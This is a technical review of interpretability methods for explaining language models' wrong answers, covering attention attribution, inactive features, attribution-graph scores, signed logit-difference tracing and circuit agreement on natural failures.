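Anthropic researchers later developed a method for explaining where attention heads attend. A head gives each earlier position a score by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with one from the earlier position, the key. Both vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, so in a standard attention layer the score is

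score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x(q) and x(k) are the residual streams at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write each residual stream as a sum of features, a bias and the reconstruction loss. Multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features. If feature i is active at the query position and feature j at the key position, with activations a(i) and a(j) and directions v(i) and v(j), their term is

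a(i) × a(j) × v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

A large positive term means this pair makes the head attend more to the earlier position. All the terms, including those for the bias and the loss, add up to the score.

The method also calculates how much of each edge passes through each attention head, so that a researcher knows which heads to examine. This is difficult with transcoders, because one feature can influence another several layers later through many sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, they lose exact linear attribution through the MLP layers, and an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. They also tried two alternatives that kept transcoders or something similar,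 but the reconstruction losses built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

With the new method, Kamath and colleagues explained much of the "Sally" example. The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the feature for such names from the keys of these heads, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

For the multiple-choice question, the attention heads that carry the answer attend more to positions where "correct answer" features are active. When researchers weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed. The model could make errors in the same way, by marking the wrong option as correct and then outputting its letter, but the experiment does not show that this happens without intervention.

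Knowing which attention heads carry an edge can help explain a model's answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from mostly generic features on the word "banana". These inputs differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. The attention heads differed clearly, with one set carrying the information when the colour fitted the object and another when it did not. On the yellow prompt, replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". A graph of features alone could therefore trace a wrong "Yes" back to "banana" without showing what went wrong.

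The method explains a head's scores but not its attention pattern, because a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, so each position's weight also depends on the other positions' scores. Suppose a head attends only to options B and C, and C has a score of 2. If B's score falls from 3 to 1, attention to C rises from 27% to 73%, although C's score has not changed. A researcher who looked only at the pairs of features behind C's score would miss the cause. The method provides the terms for B, including negative ones, but it cannot yet identify the important inhibitory effects automatically.

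Kamath and colleagues also leave the role of position for later work. If the text mentions two aunts, for example, the model should presumably copy the name of the more recent one. In many models, positional information enters the attention scores without passing through the residual stream, so residual stream features cannot fully account for it.

Heads can also compensate for one another. To change the "Sally" output, the team had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. An explanation that includes only the heads active on the original prompt omits these backups.

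Reconstruction loss also remains a problem. In the multiple-choice example, the "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question. Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the team could not work out how the model recognised the right year. This step would often matter most in explaining a wrong answer. The method has also been slow to reach other researchers. Hanna and colleagues still listed attribution from attention patterns as something they hoped to add to *circuit-tracer*.

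### Features that stayed inactive

A model can also give a wrong answer because a feature that should have been active was not. Lindsey and colleagues explain the made-up Karpathy citation this way. In their account, the features for declining to answer were suppressed, and the graph omits them by default.

The graph may also omit the features that suppressed an inactive feature. If a feature's only role was to keep another one inactive, it has no outgoing edge, because the feature it acted on is not in the graph. Its influence is therefore zero, and pruning removes it. Counting negative weights by their absolute value does not help, because there is no edge to count.

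A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can easily add it to the graph, and its incoming edges show why it was inactive. Suppose a feature for declining to answer has a threshold of 2. Its inputs might be +3.1 from features for unanswerable questions and −1.8 from features for familiar names, or only +1.3 from the features for unanswerable questions. The sum is 1.3 either way, but in the first case the familiar-name features suppressed it, while in the second the unanswerable-question features were too weak to activate it.

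The right feature is hard to find among tens of millions of inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues narrow the search by comparing pairs of similar prompts on which the model behaves differently. To study how Haiku recognises names, they used prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and considered features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. They expect such comparisons to be important in much future work. When the model answers a prompt wrongly, the natural comparison is a similar prompt that it answers correctly.

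This remedy depends on the choice of comparison prompt. Two prompts about different people will differ in many features unrelated to the mistake, and a feature that is inactive on both won't show up at all. The researcher also needs some idea of what went wrong to choose a useful comparison, which an ordinary graph doesn't require. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. That search would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because removing either one would leave it inactive.

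Examining connections across many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. The raw weights between features include many connections that never matter, and researchers filter them out by checking which features are active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection that would explain the suppression.

### Choosing nodes by hand

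After pruning, a researcher has to choose which nodes to show and how to group them. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate that this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. The final diagram usually shows a small part of the pruned graph, and grouping features into a supernode also hides the connections among them.

*DifFRACT* gives unusually full figures for this kind of selection. The researchers looked through roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each. The pruned graphs they measured had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features, so they probably inspected between a tenth and a third of a typical graph. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. This guards against reporting only successes, but a graph that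 suggested no clear explanation was unlikely to be kept.

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how well their simplified diagrams account for the model's output. They argue that the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that an addition prompt is a maths problem. A low score would therefore be little evidence about whether the highlighted mechanism is right. They left it to future work to find a principled way to separate the interesting parts and measure what is lost. One possibility they mention is to compare related prompts and ignore their shared features.

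This simplification is reasonable for a correct answer but riskier for a wrong one, because nobody knows beforehand which parts are uninteresting. In the chocolate soup example, ordinary cooking features contributed more than the features for reward-model biases that the researchers had reason to look for. Ignoring what related prompts have in common could also remove the cause of a mistake the model makes on all of them.

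Researchers can score a simplified diagram. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically, typically into 30 to 50 supernodes, and defines versions of the replacement and completeness scores that give credit only to the features in those groups. Everything left out of the groups then counts as unexplained, along with the error nodes.

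## Measuring how much of a wrong answer is untraced

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, replacement and completeness, to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes. The scores help compare transcoders, but neither shows whether the untraced part pushed the model towards a wrong answer or away from it. To find that out, a researcher has to trace back from the logit difference between the wrong token and the right one, and keep the sign of each contribution.

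### How the two scores work

Both scores use the influence matrix B from the pruning step. Each entry of B sums the strengths of all paths between two nodes, using the normalised edge weights in A. For a given node, B gives the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. If the graph has several output tokens, the walk starts at one of them, chosen according to the probabilities the model gave them. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share of the total absolute weight of the incoming edges. It stops at a token or error node, since only these have no inputs.

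The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

replacement score = Σ B(output, e), summed over all tokens e

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes this score as the fraction of paths from tokens to outputs that run entirely through features. Stronger paths count for more. A path that contains even one error node doesn't count, so the score gives no credit for tracing part of a path.

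The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs separately. Let r(n) be the share of node n's input that comes from error nodes and i(n) the node's influence on the output, with the output itself counting as 1. Then

completeness score = Σ i(n) × (1 − r(n)) / Σ i(n)

where the sums run over the features and outputs, since tokens and error nodes have no inputs to account for. An error node far from the output lowers this score only a little.

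In the small invented graph from the discussion of pruning, the output gets 75% of its input from feature X and 25% from feature Y. X gets half its input from the token "is" and half from an error node, and Y gets all of its input from the token "records". The walk ends at the error node with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the replacement score is 0.625. In the completeness score, the output and Y count in full and X counts half, which gives (1 + 0.25 + 0.375) / 2 = 0.81. The same error node therefore lowers the replacement score by 0.375 and the completeness score by about 0.19.

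Ameisen and colleagues checked whether influence corresponds to anything in the original model by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. A feature's influence was a better predictor of the change in output probabilities than its activation or its direct edge to the output. For pairs of features, influence and the effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72. These results support using influence to rank features, but both checks compared only the size of effects and did not cover error nodes.

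### Reported scores

The scores that Ameisen and colleagues print for the 18-layer model come from transcoders with 10 million features:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length, on another prompt | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness raised to the power of path length | 0.60 | 0.40 |

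These figures appear beside links to two graphs of what seems to be a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They are not averages, which Ameisen and colleagues plot separately for transcoders of several sizes. The linked graphs use the default pruning, and it is unclear whether the scores are for the graphs before or after pruning.

The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, which may be because their paths differ in length (last row of the table). If a researcher can trace 80% of the influence at each step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 of it. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.40. The per-layer transcoders would keep 0.56 over the shorter path, so most of the gap comes from the number of steps. This rough calculation treats every step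 as equally complete and every path as equally long, and it takes the path lengths from a different prompt, the analogy about Copenhagen. Its close match with the printed scores is probably partly luck.

More recent transcoders score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The prompts and models differ from those of Ameisen and colleagues, so better transcoders may not explain all of the improvement.

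The type of text can also change the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* measured both scores on unpruned graphs of 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. Both rose with conversation length. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that tokens may account for less of the influence, but it does not determine the cause. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean something different for a six-turn conversation than for one sentence.

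A smaller reconstruction loss also doesn't guarantee a better replacement score. In a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder designs for GPT-2 on 260 prompts. Adding a linear shortcut from a layer's input to its estimated output reduced the loss of per-layer transcoders but did not improve their replacement scores. The team suspects that the shortcut passes on losses from earlier layers. Further training to make the whole replacement model behave more like the original brought its output probabilities closer to the original's, but this didn't raise the score either. The researchers also report that error nodes are often so prevalent that the important circuits cannot be traced at all.

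None of these averages is specific to wrong answers. Ameisen and colleagues computed their graph scores on 260 prompts. They seem to have selected these by the same rule as in their next-token test, which kept only tokens the model predicted correctly. Scores could well be lower for natural failures, for the same reasons that wrong answers might leave more reconstruction loss. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that error nodes often carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual inputs.

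### Counting pruned nodes as untraced

Both scores can include what pruning removes if the researcher keeps each node's original input shares and treats every share from a pruned node as if it came from an error node.

In the small graph, pruning at the default threshold removes feature Y and the token "records". The output's traced share is now 75%, all from X, and X's traced share is still 50%. The replacement score falls from 0.625 to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and completeness falls from 0.81 to (0.75 + 0.375) / 1.75 = 0.64.

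The calculation has to use the original shares. Recalculating them from the surviving nodes would make X appear to supply all of the output's input, giving scores of 0.50 and 0.75 and hiding part of the loss from pruning. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the score applies to the full or the pruned graph, and how the calculation treats pruned nodes.

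Counting both kinds of gap together also helps researchers decide how to make a graph readable. They can train a transcoder with very few active features, which increases the reconstruction loss, or train one with more active features and prune harder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of equal size and found that a mixture worked best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

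### Why the scores miss the direction of the residue

The matrix A contains absolute values, so a node that favours the wrong token and one that opposes it count alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "a" instead of "an" and that a researcher traces back from the logit difference, the lead of the wrong token over the right one. Two features, fed only by tokens, and one error node contribute to it directly:

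| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature X | +2.0 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Feature Y | −1.8 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Error node | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Lead of the wrong token | +1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Replacement score | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Completeness score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Error node as a share of the lead | 80% | 120% | −27% |
| Lead without the error node | +0.2 | −0.2 | +3.8 |

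In case 1, the absolute contributions add up to 4.6, of which the error node supplies 0.8, so the replacement score is 3.8 / 4.6 = 0.83. The completeness score is (0.83 + 0.83) / 1.83 = 0.90, because the output has a traced share of 0.83 and the two features, with a combined influence of 0.83, have no untraced input. The error node supplies 80% of the lead because X and Y almost cancel, even though both scores make the graph look nearly complete.

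Case 2 has only slightly lower scores, but its features alone would have produced the right answer, so any account of the mistake that uses only X and Y must be wrong or at least missing something essential. Case 3 has exactly the same scores as case 1, although its features fully account for the mistake and its error node counteracted the mistake.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In case 1, this would remove Y and reduce the replacement score to 2.0 / 2.8 = 0.71. In case 2, the score would be 0.57. These lower scores are a stronger warning, but they exclude the evidence for the right answer, so a researcher still could not tell from them whether the wrong answer would have won without the error node.

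Contributions from error nodes differ in sign in real graphs. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the interactive graph that Ameisen and colleagues published lists the inputs to a feature for discussions of basketball. Ten are error nodes. Three support the feature, with a total of +0.043, and seven oppose it, with a total of −0.093. Together, they made the feature less active. Summing their absolute values would give 0.136 of untraced input and would not show this net effect.

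The absolute values are a reasonable choice for the scores' intended use because they keep every score between 0 and 1, even when a node's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does poorly. They say they do not treat the scores as fundamental quantities. But a score of 0.83 does not mean that the graph explains 83% of a mistake.

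### Tracing back from the logit difference

Researchers already used logit differences before attribution graphs existed. *Attribution Patching*, for example, measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" when GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". For a wrong answer, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, subtract in the other direction:

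Δℓ = h · (u(wrong) − u(right))

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer, and u(wrong) and u(right) are the vectors that convert it into the two tokens' logits. If an error node adds 3.0 to the logit of "a" and 2.2 to the logit of "an", it contributes only the difference, 0.8, to the lead.

By default, the *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues starts from the ten most probable next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, so its scores combine effects on several logits. The error node that adds 3.0 to "a" and 2.2 to "an" would then look far more influential than one that adds 0.4 to "a" and subtracts 0.4 from "an", although both contribute 0.8 to the lead of "a" over "an".

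Changing the target is not enough, because the three cases in the table already use the logit difference. The researcher must also keep the signs while tracing further back. This is possible because a feature's activation, once above the threshold, equals the sum of its inputs. The researcher can therefore divide the feature's contribution to the lead among those inputs in proportion to their size, including negative ones, and then do the same for the features among them. At the end, only nodes without inputs are left:

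lead = T + E + c

T is the total that traces back to tokens, E is the total from error nodes, and c is a constant from the biases in the network and the transcoders.

Suppose the target of the small graph is the lead of "a" over "an". Feature X adds 3 and Y subtracts 1, so the lead is 2. Half of X's input comes from the error node, so the error node contributes +1.5 to the lead. The tokens contribute +1.5 through X and −1 through Y, for a total of +0.5. The error node therefore accounts for 75% of the lead, twice the 37.5% implied by the replacement score.

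The next step is to compare E with the lead, both in logits. If E is at least as large as the lead, the rest of the graph favours the right answer or is neutral, and its features can't fully explain the mistake. If all the error nodes that favour the wrong token add up to less than the lead, removing any combination of them would leave the wrong token ahead, as long as everything else stayed the same. The features would then be enough to produce the mistake, even if the error nodes made it more likely.

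The same calculation can include pruned nodes. The researcher adds up their signed contributions before removing them and reports the total next to E. In the earlier example with 100 weak nodes, this total would be +0.8 against a lead of +0.2, so the pruned nodes would account for 400% of the lead. In the replacement score, the same nodes account for 20% of the influence.

### Limits of signed shares

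Signed shares can be negative or exceed 100%. In case 1, the error node supplies 80% of the lead, while X supplies 200% and Y −180%. The percentages also become very large when the lead is small. If the lead were 0.05, an error node that contributed 0.2 would have a share of 400%, though its effect is tiny compared with most others. Giving the lead and the contributions in logits is clearer.

Cancellation can also make the residue look small. If the wrong token's lead is 1.0, two error nodes that contribute +3.0 and −2.9 to it have a net effect of +0.1, so the residue seems to account for only 10% of the lead. But the graph doesn't show where either contribution comes from, and a slightly different prompt might change one and not the other. Researchers should report the total for error nodes that favour the wrong token separately from the total for those that oppose it.

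Tracing through several steps can itself produce large terms that cancel. Suppose a feature receives +10 from a token and −9 from an error node, and passes its activation of 1 on to the lead unchanged. Signed tracing then assigns +10 to the token and −9 to the error node, although the feature moved the lead by only 1. This may be the best argument for also keeping the unsigned scores, which would show here that both inputs were large.

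Feature thresholds cause a different problem. In the first worked example of an attribution graph, an error node supplied 1.3 of a feature's total input of 3.0. Signed tracing assigns 43% of the feature's effect to that error node, but without the node the feature would be inactive and have no effect. The signed share splits up the contributions made on the prompt, so it can greatly understate the effect of removing the error node.

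Signed contributions can also fail as predictions because the reconstruction loss changes when anything before it changes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tested predictions of how interventions would change the logit of a correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Predicting no change was off by 0.237 on average. Predictions that used the exact values of later features but the reconstruction loss from before the intervention were slightly worse, off by 0.269.

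A large signed contribution may also not explain why the model failed on this prompt. If the error node adds 0.8 to the lead of "a" on every prompt of the same kind, including those on which the model correctly writes "an", that contribution is part of a general preference for "a". Something else must then differ on the failed prompt, perhaps a weaker feature Y. Comparing the signed contributions with those on a similar prompt that the model gets right would show this.

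### Choosing the token to compare with

The logit difference requires a correct token to compare with the wrong one, and for many wrong answers there is no obvious choice. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the natural comparison is "Canberra", but a correct answer could also begin with "The". An error node that favours "Sydney" over "Canberra" might favour "The" over both, in which case its contributions to the two logit differences would have opposite signs.

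Researchers can also use different comparisons to study different questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a paper by Karpathy, a researcher could have compared the first word of the made-up title with the first word of one of his real titles to study why the model chose this title over another. To study why the model named any paper at all, the researcher could have compared it with the first word of a refusal. The residue might be small for one question and large for the other.

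For longer outputs, Tan and colleagues look for the earliest token at which the output departs from a correct course. Four language models each propose a token, and human annotators check the cases in which at least two agree. The researchers then compare the wrong token with the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct answer when substituted for it. They also require the wrong token to lead by more than 1 logit, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable as the right one. They note that running the same model at lower numerical precision can change logit differences by up to about 0.5, so explanations of smaller leads might not be stable.

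Under these tests, Tan and colleagues found no suitable pair for about four in five of the 926 failures. They found pairs for 40.7% of failures on a mathematics benchmark, but only 17.0% to 20.8% on benchmarks for instruction following, coding and agent tasks. The rule on the size of the lead excludes the narrowest mistakes, where a small untraced contribution could most easily have decided the answer. A study that follows this rule may therefore underestimate how much the residue matters in failures generally.

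### What tools and papers report

Existing software calculates most of what a signed measure needs. As Hanna and Ameisen explain, the direct effect of an error node is the gradient at its output multiplied by the reconstruction loss vector, so it is signed. According to the documentation for Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer*, the program computes this effect for each error node on every feature and output logit. The documentation also demonstrates how to set a custom target. The graph interface shows signed inputs one node at a time, but the standard scores discard the signs when they combine these effects.

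Published analyses mostly do the same, or keep signs for other parts of the model:

| Study | What it reports | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | total and average influence of error nodes | apparently not |
| *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* | influence of features and groups of features | defined with a sign, but ranked by absolute value |
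| Tan and colleagues | contributions of input tokens and internal states to the lead | yes, but the method has no error nodes |

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. For each important feature, the researchers multiply the vector it adds to the residual stream by the vector for each possible year, which shows which years the feature promotes or suppresses. Error nodes appear in the graph, but the heatmaps of these results cover only features. The same multiplication would show which years an error node promotes or suppresses, at least through its direct effect on the output.

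*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) keeps the signs of contributions in a study of natural failures, in which language models write a minus instead of a plus in mathematics, or the reverse. One of its six predictions, fixed in advance for five models, is that certain layers raise the logit of the sign the model wrote. This prediction concerns the output of whole layers, which includes both what a transcoder would reproduce and what it would miss. The approach therefore avoids the reconstruction loss but does not separate the readable part of the output from the unreadable part.

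Tan and colleagues avoid error nodes by using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit difference backwards through the original model according to fixed rules. They chose a variant that does not strictly preserve the total from layer to layer, because it identified important input tokens more accurately than the alternatives. The contributions it assigns therefore need not add up to the logit difference, and a researcher could report the gap, with its sign, as another untraced amount.

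## Whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers

Researchers can also test whether the untraced part matters by removing it and running what is left. If the explanation contains the cause of a wrong answer, what is left should still produce that answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on more than 5,000 natural failures, using circuits rather than attribution graphs. On their main task, the circuits reproduced nearly all of the model's right answers but usually only a minority of its wrong ones.

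### The task and the hand-made circuit

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" names two people, repeats one of them as the giver and stops before the recipient. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this task. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

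Their circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads. Some of them detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. Of the earlier names, the name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", which they copy to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would lower its training loss when it is wrong.

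To test the circuit, they used mean ablation, replacing the output of every other attention head with its average over similar prompts that name three different people. This preserves what these prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which name is repeated. With the circuit's 26 heads and the MLP layers left intact, the right name's average lead over the wrong one was 87% of its lead in the full model.

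Wang and colleagues already had evidence that their circuit was missing something. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two average leads differed by up to 3.09 logits, depending on the set of heads. The full model's original lead was 3.56.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues give each prompt a fixed list of possible answers and take the one with the highest logit as the answer of the model or circuit. For IOI, the list contains just the two names. They then compute two shares:

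correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

When there are more than two possible answers, a circuit reproduces the model's error only if it gives the same wrong answer.

GPT-2 small answered 884 of their 100,000 IOI test prompts wrongly. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts without reproducing a single failure. The standard faithfulness score can hide this too. It compares averages:

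F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong answer with the highest logit, and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same average lead as the model. In an invented example, suppose the right name leads by 4 logits in the model on 99 prompts, and the wrong name leads by 1 logit on the hundredth. The model's average lead is 3.95. A circuit in which the right name leads by 3.8 logits on all 100 prompts scores 3.8 / 3.95 = 0.96 if the empty model's average lead is zero. The circuit's correct agreement is 100% and its error agreement is zero.

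The real results for IOI under mean ablation look much like this:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, three runs | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's failures. All four circuits reproduce fewer, because they give the right name on most prompts where the model is wrong. The hand-made circuit's two agreement figures imply that it answers about 99.4% of prompts correctly, slightly more than the model's 99.1%. On the failed prompts, something outside the circuit must have pushed the model towards the wrong name. Mean ablation removes that influence, so the circuit gives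 the right name but does not show why the model failed.

Scores above 1 have a similar meaning. The Edge Pruning circuits give the right name a lead about 49% larger than the model's, with both leads measured relative to the empty circuit's. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had warned that a faithful circuit may lack components that lower the model's performance.

The automated methods missed the failures even though, in these experiments, all three were set up to match the model's full output distribution, whether its answer was right or wrong. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the model's output probabilities change little, EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to switch off. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the IOI circuits were failures, so a circuit could miss all of them and still match the model well on average.

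### Close decisions and other ablation rules

Circuits might show low error agreement simply because models often fail on near ties, which any disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a right answer to pair with each failure, one that the model had preferred by the same margin to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI failures.

Under mean ablation, the gap between correct and error agreement shrank only from 84 to 80 percentage points for the hand-made circuit, and from 57 to 40 for EAP-IG. Some gap remained for all four circuits under all three ablation rules tested, so closeness does not fully explain the gap on this task.

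The ablation rule affects agreement. Resample ablation replaces an omitted head's output with its output on one other prompt, rather than its average output over many prompts. This raised the hand-made circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6% but lowered its correct agreement from 99.5% to 91.2%.

Most of that gain looks like noise. Under resampling, the circuit chose the wrong name on 40.0% of the matched prompts that the model got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right. Under mean ablation, the figures were 14.8% and 5.1%. Resampling made wrong names more common in both groups, but the difference between the groups grew only from 9.7 to 11.3 percentage points. EAP-IG does better by this measure, with a difference of about 25 points under either form of ablation, though its circuit is also far larger than those of the other automated methods.

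The third rule, optimal ablation, replaces each omitted component with a constant trained to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. The hand-made circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the failures under this rule, even though the training could have helped it.

### Tasks where the gap is smaller

On a programming task, one circuit reproduced a model's wrong answers slightly better than its right ones. The model, which has four layers and no MLPs, reads a Python function and part of its docstring (a description of what the function does), then picks the next argument from 14 candidates. It got 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges had an error agreement of 69.4% and a correct agreement of 65.6%. A hand-made circuit for the same task had an error agreement of 35.8% and a correct agreement of 77.1%.

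The faithfulness scores rank the two circuits in the opposite order. The hand-made circuit scored 1.017, almost perfect, and the EAP-IG circuit only 0.651. A researcher who chose between them by faithfulness would have picked the hand-made circuit, which misses nearly two thirds of the failures.

A small gap can also mean that a circuit matches the model poorly on both right and wrong answers. For example, resampling reduced the hand-made docstring circuit's gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

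The remaining tests use tasks from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. Zhang and colleagues extracted EAP-IG circuits of many sizes from Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, using subtraction problems and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Gemma failed on 430 of the 1,119 ARC-Challenge questions used to find its circuits, so failures were not rare there. Even so, its circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

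Closeness explains much more of the gap between right and wrong answers on the science questions than on IOI. With 2% of the edges, Llama's ARC-Challenge circuit preserved 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of those that were as close as the failures. It reproduced 54.9% of the failures, so it did slightly better on wrong answers at equal closeness. On ARC-Easy, however, Gemma's circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still showed gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching. The matched comparison for subtraction is too small to be conclusive, because Llama failed on only 56 test prompts and 20 of those could be matched with a right answer.

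*MIB* has a score meant to reward circuits that include harmful components as well as helpful ones. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, added up over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends this score for explaining a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. But the score still uses the average lead over many prompts. Gemma's ARC-Easy circuits scored very well, at 0.039, despite their gaps in agreement.

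### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to recover the lost failures. When they gave failures half the total weight in the ACDC search for an IOI circuit, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching with 500 failures and 500 right answers gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

They also took the replacement values from prompts that the model had failed on. This raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the wrong name's logit reproduced at least as many failures and lost about as many right answers. The constant makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often without explaining why the model did so on particular prompts. A rise in error agreement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains the model's errors unless it exceeds the rise from adding a constant.

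Adding a constant can improve both measures. For a Qwen circuit on ARC-Challenge, a separate constant for each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The ablation had presumably distorted the model's preferences among the letters, and the constants corrected part of this. They make the circuit's output more like the model's without adding any of the missing computation.

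The most successful repair added attention heads to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Zhang and colleagues defined 25 positions in a prompt, such as the last token or the second mention of the subject. Each head at each position is one node, which gives 3,600 nodes, of which the original circuit uses 26. The search for further nodes went as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate which omitted nodes would help most.
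2. Add the most promising ones, alone and in groups, and run each enlarged circuit on all the training prompts.
3. Keep the addition with the best score. The score rewards error agreement, and it penalises extra nodes and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.
4. At the end, drop every added node that the circuit can do without.

The resulting circuit had 63 extra nodes. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on correct answers. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

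Random additions with the same structure also helped, but much less, reaching a median error agreement of 29.3% and never more than 41.3%. A constant bias towards the wrong name, set to preserve as many right answers as the 63 nodes did, reached 20.4%. The selected nodes must therefore carry information about which prompts the model fails on.

A test with resampling supports this. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the nodes under mean ablation, but error agreement still rose under resampling, from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. A mere bias towards the wrong name would have lowered correct agreement. The drop in correct agreement under mean ablation is less certain. On another 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow.

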